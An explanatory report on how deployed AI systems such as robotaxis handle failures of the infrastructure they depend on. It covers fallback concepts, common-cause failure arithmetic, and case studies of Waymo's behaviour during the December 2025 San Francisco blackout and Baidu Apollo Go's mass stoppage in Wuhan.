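# How AI systems should behave when the infrastructure they depend on fails

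## What do AI systems assume about their surroundings, and what can they do when those fail?

A deployed AI system relies on things its makers did not build and do not run. A driverless taxi needs traffic lights, satellite positions and a mobile network. A hospital triage tool, which ranks patients by urgency, needs their records and test results. A software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other programs, needs those programs to respond. Each of these is an infrastructure dependency, which is something outside the system that it needs to work as designed. Long before AI, engineers asked what a machine should do when such a dependency fails, and they settled the question for some machines.

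A traffic signal's roadside cabinet holds a controller unit, which selects and times the lights, and a separate conflict monitor, which checks the result. FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, defines the monitor as a device that detects and responds to conflicting signals and improper voltages. If two crossing streets both show green, the monitor switches the whole intersection to flashing. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, recommends flashing red on every side in this case. California's signal manual, Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), also requires every signal to have an independent flasher that keeps working even if someone removes the controller, the monitor or both.

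Drivers also have rules to follow when a signal fails. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21457*, they stop at a flashing red and then proceed as they would at a stop sign. If a power cut disables the flasher too, they treat the dead signal as an all-way stop, according to California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*. The state's vehicle code, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), settles most ties by requiring the vehicle on the left to yield when two enter together. Traffic slows down, but both fallbacks are in place before anything breaks, and neither needs the part that failed, since the flasher works without the controller and the all-way stop works without electricity.

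### Explicit and silent faults

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a service departs from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. One system's failure can be a fault for another system that depends on it. For example, a failure of the electricity grid is a fault for a traffic signal, and the signal's failure is then a fault for a driverless taxi.

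How a system can respond to a fault depends largely on whether anything signals it. Avizienis and colleagues call a failure "signaled" when a detecting mechanism raises a warning and "unsignaled" when none does. Similarly, this report calls a fault explicit when it comes with an error message, a timeout or some other plain sign, and silent when the dependency returns a plausible answer that is wrong, stale or incomplete. Avizienis and colleagues use "silent failure" differently, to mean that a service sends nothing at all. A system that expects a message can catch that with a timer, so this report counts it as explicit. Every kind of dependency can fail in both ways.

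| Dependency | An explicit fault | A silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | The lamps go dark | Two crossing streets both show green |
| Power | The supply cuts out | A worn backup battery shows a full charge |
| Connectivity | A request times out | An old message arrives late and looks new |
| Positioning and sensors | The receiver reports no satellite fix | The receiver reports a position two streets away |
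| Records | The database refuses the login | The file opens without the patient's newest allergy |
| Software services | The service returns an error code | The service returns yesterday's price as today's |

The conflict monitor turns a silent fault into an explicit one. A driver facing a green light cannot tell that the cross street also has green, but knows at once that something is wrong when the light flashes red. Avizienis and colleagues point out that detectors can themselves fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss. Tuning a detector to miss fewer losses usually leads to more false alarms.

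### The vocabulary of falling back

Much of the language for describing how systems respond to such failures comes from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a system is designed to function. These include weather, place, time of day and infrastructure, in the form of certain road features. One of the standard's examples is a highway driving feature whose domain requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the car relies on its map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead, but if they stay faded, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over.

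This scheme can miss failures outside the vehicle. SAE International's term "system failure" covers malfunctions in the automation or the rest of the vehicle, so it doesn't include a dark traffic signal. A dark signal counts as an exit from the operational design domain only if the designers listed working signals as a condition. If they didn't list a dependency, its failure may not trigger any response.

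Fallback is what a system does when it can no longer do its task normally, and it is a separate ability from the task itself. At what SAE International calls Level 3, a car does all the driving within its domain but may need a person to perform the fallback. At Level 4, the car must perform the fallback alone by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot finish a trip. SAE International's definition allows anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot. Proposed guidance for the United Nations' new driving rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows a similar range, from stopping in lane to finding the nearest parking spot.

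Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, sort fallbacks by how they end. A fail-safe design moves at once to a safe inactive state, usually a standstill. A fail-degraded design continues within tighter limits, for instance by driving slowly and only as far as the shoulder. A fail-operational design keeps performing the essential task. Shinde and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for full performance through duplicated or diverse equipment, which is stricter than necessary. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that a fail-operational vehicle need not duplicate every function, so long as the required capabilities survive. A hospital that uses generator power to light its operating theatres but not its cafeteria is fail-operational in this looser sense. It is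 also an example of graceful degradation, the planned loss of some function or performance by a system that stays safe and useful. If the hospital lost whichever rooms happened to be on the wrong circuit, the degradation would not be graceful, because the loss would be unplanned.

Avizienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Under this older definition, a system doesn't have to stop to be fail-safe, and stopping is safe only where it does little harm.

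A fallback can also exist in the design and be missing on the day. Shinde and colleagues grade fallback ability in four classes, from T0 (seamless and fully redundant) to T3 (none that the vehicle can achieve). They then compare the class that the designers claim with the class that the evidence supports in a particular scene:

ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose a truck's makers claim that it can reliably pull over to the shoulder, which is class T1. Where parked cars block the shoulder, the truck can at best stop in its lane, which is closer to T2, so the gap between the claimed class and the achievable one is one. With a gap of one, the makers should qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck out of such places. If the gap is two or more, the claim is invalid there unless they change the design or the operating domain. The truck must also complete the maneuver within what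 car engineers call the fault-tolerant time interval, the time before the fault can cause harm.

### Five responses and what each one needs

When something outside an AI system fails, the system has five options, each with its own requirements: continue normally, continue with reduced function, stop, hand over control, or ask for help.

Continuing normally is the right response more often than it might seem. A navigation app that loses its connection for ten seconds, with the route already stored, has no reason to do anything else. Continuing normally requires a substitute that is good enough for the job and some reason to believe that it is. It is also the default after a silent fault, since nothing prompts any other response.

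A system can continue with reduced function only if someone has defined a smaller task in advance and enough of its parts still work to do it. SAE International describes a "limp-home mode" that, by design, limits a car's speed or range of movement during the fallback. A triage tool without laboratory results might still rank patients by pulse and blood pressure, if its makers have checked how well it ranks them that way. The people who rely on the output also need to know that the system is working with reduced function.

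To stop safely, a system needs a safe place to stop and often enough power to get there. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach its minimal risk condition. Some machines have no safe place to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems with bodies, argues that no response is universally safe, because a robot that is balancing or carrying a load can do harm by halting at once. Stopping can also cause problems in software, where an agent that stops halfway through moving files leaves them split between two locations.

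A handover passes control, or a decision, from the system to a person. It needs someone who is present, qualified and attentive, so a driverless taxi with a passenger asleep in the back has nobody to hand over to. It also needs time. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover, so a handover depends on the car's remaining abilities. When a radar fails, for example, the car slows down and keeps driving while the person gets ready.

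Asking for help, by contrast, leaves control with the system. In remote assistance, a person at a distance answers the vehicle's question, and the vehicle does all the driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. This requires a working network, a free assistant and a picture that the assistant can trust. A single car will normally have all three, but if a few hundred cars ask the same question in the same minute, they will have to queue for an assistant.

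Designers make much of this choice before any fault occurs, because a system can only respond in ways it has been equipped for. Ferreira and Fallahi treat the policy after a fault as part of a vehicle's architecture, with three settings: carry on as normal, drive in a degraded mode, or only manoeuvre to a safe stop. The same broken part calls for different spare equipment under each setting, since a car that must keep driving needs more of its parts to keep working than one that only has to pull over.

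### Shared causes

The examples so far each involve one dependency failing alone, but outages seldom affect only one. For example, a driverless taxi might be in a district that loses electricity after dark. The taxi has its own battery, and its cameras and computers still work. But the traffic signals are out, and so are the street lights, which leaves the cameras with less light. The mobile masts also fail, either immediately or when their batteries run down, and the taxi then loses live traffic data and its connection to remote assistance. A designer may have listed these as separate dependencies, but they all relied on the same grid. Every other taxi in the district loses them too, so even where a mast still works, the requests for help arrive together, as they did when a blackout darkened San Francisco's traffic signals.

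This is a common-cause failure: one event disables many components, or many units of a fleet, at once. The most careful work on the idea comes from nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such events as multiple failures from shared root causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets that cause reach several components, such as a common cable, a common room or the same maintenance mistake.

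The arithmetic shows why they take the trouble. Suppose a system has two backups, and each fails on 1% of the occasions when the system needs it. If the two are independent, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those occasions, or once in 10,000. Now run both from one power supply. However good the backups are, they fail together at least as often as the supply does. If the supply fails once in 1,000 occasions and each backup keeps its own 1%, the chance of losing both is

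0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

or eleven times in 10,000. Ten of the eleven come from the supply. Perfect backups would remove only the eleventh.

Adding more backups does not help much either. Engineers often write β (beta) for the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. With N backups that each fail with probability q, the chance that all fail together is roughly

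βq + ((1 − β)q)^N

Ten independent backups that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in 10²⁰ occasions. If just one in a hundred of their failures has a shared cause (β = 0.01), they would all fail together about once in 10,000 occasions, which is no better than two fully independent backups. In practice β is hard to know, and a designer who leaves it out is in effect assuming it is zero.

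Shared software is easy to overlook. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, extend this kind of calculation to programs in digital control systems, again using shared cause and coupling mechanism. Running identical copies of a program on two computers protects against one computer breaking, but not against a mistake in the program, because both copies contain it. Robotaxis in a fleet run copies of the same program, so a street scene that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that supposedly redundant parts may also share communication and calibration.

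Sensors have the same problem in a milder form. Ferreira and Fallahi combine overlapping sensors with a rule in which each additional sensor closes part of the remaining gap. Two sensors that each supply 0.9 of a needed capability together supply 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. They warn that this is a rule of thumb, not a probability, and that anything that degrades the sensors together must be modelled separately. For example, fog can reduce two cameras from 0.9 to 0.3 at once, and the pair then supplies 0.51.

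The same reasoning applies to the five responses, since a second response is a backup for the first. If a robotaxi asks for help and, when no answer comes, hands over to a remote driver, both responses need the mobile network. If it asks for help and then pulls over, the second response needs a free stretch of kerb and some battery charge, neither of which depends on the network.

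## Why did robotaxis block San Francisco when the traffic signals went dark?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, told Fortune that five of the taxis had crowded the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

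The cars were designed to treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, as human drivers do, and most of the time this worked. The trouble arose because a car could also ask remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go, and it then waited for the answer. One waiting car delays only a few drivers, but on 20 December hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask, and from late afternoon their requests arrived faster than the assistants could deal with them.

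Most of the evidence comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. Two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. Both sides had a stake in the commission's response. Waymo argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission to take up, and the city wanted the commission to make robotaxi companies write and test emergency plans.

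### From the first dark signal to the suspension

The table combines the times that Waymo and the city gave.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a robotaxi blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts sending cars back to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
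| About 3 PM | 911 dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
| About 5 PM | Requests to remote assistance rise far above their usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled robotaxi on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking Grant Avenue near a fire | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
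| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

*Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports that the power cut began at about 1:09 PM. Some signals may have failed before the main outage.

Waymo and the city disagree about the early afternoon. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The city's records partly support her account, since firefighters had to move a car at the substation and dispatchers were calling the hotline about two hours before the surge. But these may have been isolated cases, and a handful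 of stuck cars might not show up in figures for a whole fleet.

It isn't clear why the surge came at about 5 PM, when signals had been dark for hours. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, told the same hearing that the cars encountered more dark intersections as the evening went on and so sent more requests for checks. The sun also sets just before five in San Francisco in late December. An unlit signal is harder to see at night, so darkness may have made the cars' readings of the signals less certain, but that is a guess.

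Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Waymo had also been relying on estimates from PG&E, the electricity company, of when the power would return, and these were too optimistic.

The suspension didn't clear the streets at once, which may be why the city's reports peaked after it. Cars with passengers still had trips to finish. Empty cars had to drive to a depot or find somewhere to park, and many must have met more dark signals on the way, each of which could prompt another request.

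### What the stoppage count measures

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power, though not all at once. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events there, the commission's term for stops of at least 120 seconds in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63 going by that percentage, someone had to retrieve the car. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's 23 December blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

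The figure of 1,593 counts stops, so a car that stopped at five intersections appears in it five times. People often misread it as the number of cars. Even the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of the March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right because only 829 entered the area. Those 829 cars averaged 1.9 stops each, but the number that stopped at least once could be anything up to 829.

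Waymo objects to treating all 1,593 stops as stops at dark signals. It attributes some to erratic driving by other people, some to congestion from the outage, and some to ordinary events such as a crowded merge or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It adds that nobody can be certain a car needed help unless an expert reviews each stop. The objection is fair with respect to what caused the stops. If all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been about 23 for every 100 crossings, so the true rate must be lower.

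A car that stands in a lane for two minutes blocks the lane whatever the reason, so Waymo's further conclusion that the count is "not indicative" of its impact on traffic doesn't follow. If the car is stuck behind another stationary robotaxi, the fleet has caused both stops. The count could understate the impact because it leaves out every stop shorter than 120 seconds, or overstate it because it may include some cars that stood safely at the kerb.

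Knowing how long the stops lasted would settle much of this, but Waymo gave no durations when the commission asked. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, company representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo at first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, but later released it. Without durations, that total is consistent with some 1,500 pauses of just over two minutes, and also with several hundred blockages of half an hour.

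### What the city recorded

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars in city records for 2 PM to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out general complaints that named no location. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car, and a fifth mentioned emergency services.

People call the authorities more often about everything during a blackout. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average. But reports about driverless cars rose sevenfold, so a general rise in calls doesn't explain them. The real number of incidents was probably higher than 42, because bus drivers, firefighters and dispatchers had more urgent work than filling in reports. Transit controllers told SFMTA about more blocked vehicles than the seven in its records, one of which was 41 minutes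 late.

The fire department's records contain three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At the substation, firefighters had to move a robotaxi before more crews could get in.
- The ambulance that set out at 5:14 PM could not pass a disabled car near Natoma and 7th Streets. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.
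- Near Grant Avenue, a robotaxi blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. The city had sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 PM. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about the car.

SFMTA did not connect any of these delays to an injury or a death.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 PM, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, while the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. The long call prompted Mayor Daniel Lurie to contact Waymo directly. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the 53-minute call with the 30 seconds that a recent state law allows for an answer.

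The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. Nothing in the city's account suggests that dark signals were involved, but Waymo had six months' warning that its link to the city could fail in an emergency.

Waymo knew of two instances in which first responders had to move the cars themselves, while the city documented at least four. Carroll told the hearing that city staff had become "default roadside assistance" for the fleet, and that this could delay help for people in life-and-death situations.

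### How a fleet overloads its assistants

The cars waited in a different queue from the dispatchers. A simple model shows how the wait in the cars' queue can grow from almost nothing to several minutes.

Suppose that N cars share c assistants. Each car drives for an average time T and then sends a request. It waits for a time W until an assistant is free, takes up s minutes of that assistant's time, and drives on. One full round takes T + W + s, so the fleet sends N/(T + W + s) requests a minute. When all the assistants are constantly busy, they complete c/s requests a minute. Over time the two rates must be equal, which gives

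W = N·s/c − T − s

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from February, gives the number of assistants on duty at any time as about 70. Take all 829 cars and all 70 assistants, and suppose that each request takes an assistant one minute. If a car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, the wait is

W = 829 × 1/70 − 5 − 1 ≈ 5.8 minutes

If it needs one only after every 20 minutes of driving, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assistants are not saturated and the formula no longer applies. About 40 of the 70 assistants are busy at any moment, and there is almost no queue.

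| Driving time between requests (T) | Wait for an assistant (W) | Cars standing still, out of 829 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Almost none | About 40 |
| 10 minutes | 0.8 minutes | About 130 |
| 5 minutes | 5.8 minutes | About 480 |
| 2 minutes | 8.8 minutes | About 690 |

With these numbers, the assistants can keep up until T falls to about 10.8 minutes. Below that, each minute cut from the driving time between requests adds a minute of waiting. So demand can grow for hours with little visible effect, and then a small further increase leaves cars stopped all over the city. This matches Waymo's account of the afternoon, with few problems until about 5 PM and a backlog soon afterwards.

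The wait is limited because the fleet has a fixed number of cars and a waiting car sends no new requests. Even if every car sent another request as soon as it moved, the wait would not exceed 10.8 minutes. A public telephone line has no such limit, because new callers keep joining however long the queue is.

The values of s and T are invented. T is determined by how often cars need human help, which Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven operators about in February 2026. The other two inputs are real figures, but they don't quite fit the case. The 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time, so the model overestimates the wait. The 70 assistants served a fleet of about 3,000 cars in several cities, so the model also underestimates it. The assistants included an emergency team that deals with collisions, police and towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight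 of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so some of them may have had other work that evening.

Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events in eleven hours, far fewer than the example implies. With T at five minutes, the assistants would answer 70 requests a minute, each after a wait of almost six minutes. Each wait would count as a stoppage event, so there would have been about 3,850 between 5 PM and 5:55 PM alone. The real queue must have handled fewer requests, perhaps because fewer assistants were free for San Francisco. For instance, with 400 cars, 20 free assistants and 15 minutes of driving between requests, cars would still wait four minutes, and there would be 1,100 stops in the same 55 minutes. These numbers are invented too, but they don't contradict Waymo's count.

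The total demand for confirmations that day was probably modest. If the cars had requested one at each of 7,000 dark signals, and each answer had taken a minute, 70 assistants could have answered them all in 100 minutes. The problem was that so many requests arrived at once, in what Waymo called a "concentrated spike".

The model leaves out two things. First, a car may work out what to do before anyone answers its request. Waymo told Senator Markey that this happens with most requests, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. Waymo also told the commission that cars at dark signals wait until an assistant has dealt with the request, so this probably helped less on 20 December. Second, a robotaxi that stops behind another robotaxi may also need help, so a queue of robotaxis can lead to more requests.

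### Other explanations

Before Waymo published its account, many people suspected the mobile network. Two days after the blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that specialists thought a loss of coverage had cut the cars off from their assistants. A Waymo spokesperson seemed to agree in part, attributing delays to the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity" in an email quoted in Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. Neither the blog post of 23 December nor the January filing repeats the point about connectivity, and both attribute the delays to the number of requests.

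A general loss of coverage doesn't fit the filings, because Waymo saw requests surge at about 5 PM and a car without a connection can't send one. Patchy coverage is harder to rule out. Mobile masts that run on batteries start to fail some hours into a power cut, so the timing would fit. A poor connection also makes each exchange take longer, which raises s in the model and so lengthens the wait. Weak coverage may have lengthened the queue, but it can't have been the main cause of a surge in requests that did arrive.

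In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, raised two further possibilities, which he labelled as speculation. In one, the remote assistants answered but the cars rejected their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that Waymo's cars can do this. But nothing in the filings suggests that it happened on any scale, and Waymo described slow answers rather than rejected ones.

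The other possibility is that Waymo managed the queue badly. Smith had seen companies across the industry rank and assign requests poorly when there were too many to answer. The order matters when robotaxis block one another, as they did in pictures from that night. If five cars are stuck in a line and an assistant answers the one at the back first, none of them can move. Waymo has not published the order in which its assistants worked. According to SFCTA, it told the March hearing that it had since created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were inadequate.

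Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they started having problems. The filings support most of this. Waymo knew of dark signals from noon and of the surge from about 5 PM, but it kept taking passengers until 5:55 PM.

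But software and operations are harder to separate than Koopman's comment implies. The cars waited because Waymo had designed them to wait for confirmation. Waymo explained that it had set up these checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the current size of the fleet. The checks may catch mistakes and take little staff time with a few dozen cars, but with hundreds of cars they require far more assistants, so either the software or the staffing has to change.

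The filings best support a combination of these explanations. A cautious rule adopted when the fleet was small produced more requests than the assistants could handle, and the company was slow to take its cars off the road when that happened. Poor ordering of the queue and weak coverage may have made things worse, but there is little evidence on either.

At the hearing, Mahmood also asked why the city should depend on assistants in the Philippines, where about half of them work, during an emergency. The distance can't have mattered much, because the cars were waiting for minutes and the typical one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the United States, according to Particle News.

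### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes to deal with dark signals. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars to expect dark signals there and reduces the number of requests.

Marking a region addresses the cause more directly, because it lengthens the driving time between requests. In the example with 829 cars, increasing that time from five minutes to ten cuts the wait from 5.8 minutes to 0.8. To eliminate the queue by hiring, Waymo would need about 138 assistants instead of 70. The alert doesn't help a car that is already waiting, but it could have brought the suspension forward by most of an hour.

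Asking less often is riskier, because the confirmation check was there to make sure that a car could cross safely, and a car in a marked region will more often decide alone. The mark can also be wrong, since power returns street by street. A region that stays marked for too long is a silent fault of the kind that the previous section described. A car that sees a lit signal would presumably obey it, but one with a blocked view of a working signal might wrongly conclude that the signal was dark. The mark also has to reach the cars, presumably over the same mobile network that a blackout can disable. Waymo has not said how many requests the marking prevents.

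Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training, but declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. One idea at the hearing was to pay workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to go and help stalled cars. Waymo already has a tool that lets some US staff prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph and leave a traffic lane. According to Interaksyon, the company said in February 2026 that it had never used this tool outside training, so nobody used it to clear an intersection during the blackout.

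### When an officer directs the traffic

The four-way-stop rule applies to a dark signal only while nobody is directing traffic. When congestion gets bad enough, a city sends police officers to direct it, as Waymo says San Francisco did on 20 December. The officers' hand signals replace the rule, so a car that correctly identifies a dark signal and takes its turn can still be doing the wrong thing.

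On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars' software on 6 November.

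The collision shows that to follow the rule, a car has to remember an officer's instruction after it loses sight of the officer. A human driver whom an officer has told to wait keeps waiting when a bus passes between them. A car that responds only to what its cameras show at each moment has no instruction to follow once the bus blocks its view. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* lists other cases that a car has to handle, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving it through a red light, or an officer directing it onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive.

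None of the reports links the collision to a power cut. The recall still matters for blackouts because a car that stops less often for confirmation will reach more intersections where an officer may be standing. The confirmation check gave an assistant a chance to notice the officer. Without it, the car itself has to detect the officer, recognise the gestures and remember them.

If hand signals fail, responders need the company's help. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi by hand, according to SFMTA. If it doesn't respond, they speak to a Waymo representative through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the representative can't move the car remotely, Waymo can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. This normally takes one crew a few minutes, but in a blackout the representative may be busy with hundreds of other cars.

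## When is stopping the wrong response to a lost connection?

The robotaxis in San Francisco could still reach their assistants and were queueing for an answer. In Wuhan, China, about a hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic on the evening of 31 March 2026, probably because they had lost contact with their operator altogether. They belonged to Baidu's Apollo Go service, which had over 1,000 cars in the city, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026).

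Police received the first reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) described cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Other drivers rear-ended several of them, though police reported no injuries. Officers and Apollo Go staff went from car to car until the early hours of 1 April, helping passengers out and towing the cars away.

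One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, the car played an automated message citing a "network issue". Lu could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

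Passengers got very different results from the in-car emergency button. ifeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly hung up on one passenger, who then called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that another passenger waited ten minutes, pressed the button and reached an agent within about a dozen seconds. The agent said it was a network fault and told the passenger to get out. The emergency line evidently still worked for some cars, so too many calls or a patchy connection explains the failures better than a complete loss of the line.

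### How much is known about the cause

The only official statement on the cause is that police suspected a "system failure". Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cited a video in which a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had fixed, and the article cited no findings from the bureau.

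Baidu came closest to a comment in May, when its chief executive, Robin Li, spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" without mentioning the outage (*Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

The most specific explanation is in ifeng Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a July news article marking a hundred days since the outage. It states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had told Wang in April that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, but he was inferring this from how many cars stopped together. By August, news reports were calling the event a cloud failure, again without naming a source.

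On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 robotaxis in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost contact with the company's servers and could not move, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*. It was one of at least four such outages in about two months.

Two details from Wuhan are harder to explain by a lost connection. If the whole cloud service had failed, every Apollo Go car on the road should have stopped. The officer's figure of at least 100 is a small part of the fleet of 1,000, though many cars may have been off duty that late in the evening. The passenger who got through in seconds also said that the car had moved jerkily before it stopped and that its screen showed an abnormality in the driving system. The message may just be how the car displays a lost connection. It could also mean that something on board had gone wrong, for example after a bad message from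 the cloud, in which case the cars may not have lost contact at all.

A lost connection is therefore the best available explanation, and the rest of the argument is based on it. But it doesn't explain why the cars didn't pull over. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after someone answered its emergency call. So it could still steer and drive at that point, and it had either been waiting for permission or regained its connection.

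Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April, and within weeks China had reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, according to Gioino (2026) in *"萝卜快跑"大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*. The cars returned in August, mostly in outlying districts. FintecDaily noted that Apollo Go updated its terms the same month to list network faults, lost communication and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

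### A definition that a bad stop can satisfy

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on what a fallback should achieve and gives a formal definition that covers most of it. The vehicle's state at time step k = 0, 1, 2 and so on is x_k, which includes details such as its position and speed. The vehicle is also in a mode σ, such as "connection lost". Each mode has a set of safe states, X_safe, which excludes collisions, and within it a smaller set of minimal-risk states, X_MRC.

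A policy is a rule that turns what the vehicle has observed into steering and braking. It counts as a valid fail-safe policy for that mode if there is some finite K for which

x_k ∈ X_safe for every k from 0 to K

x_k ∈ X_MRC for every k ≥ K

The aim is for the vehicle to reach a minimal-risk state in finite time, without breaking any safety constraint on the way, and to stay there. Ordinary safety software instead aims to keep a vehicle within safe limits while it continues its trip.

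Whether a car is safe once it reaches X_MRC depends on which states the designers include in it. Zheng and colleagues note that X_MRC usually means a stopped condition. If that includes standing still in a traffic lane, a car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 3 metres per second squared reaches X_MRC in under six seconds and about 46 metres, even if it stops in the fast lane of an elevated road.

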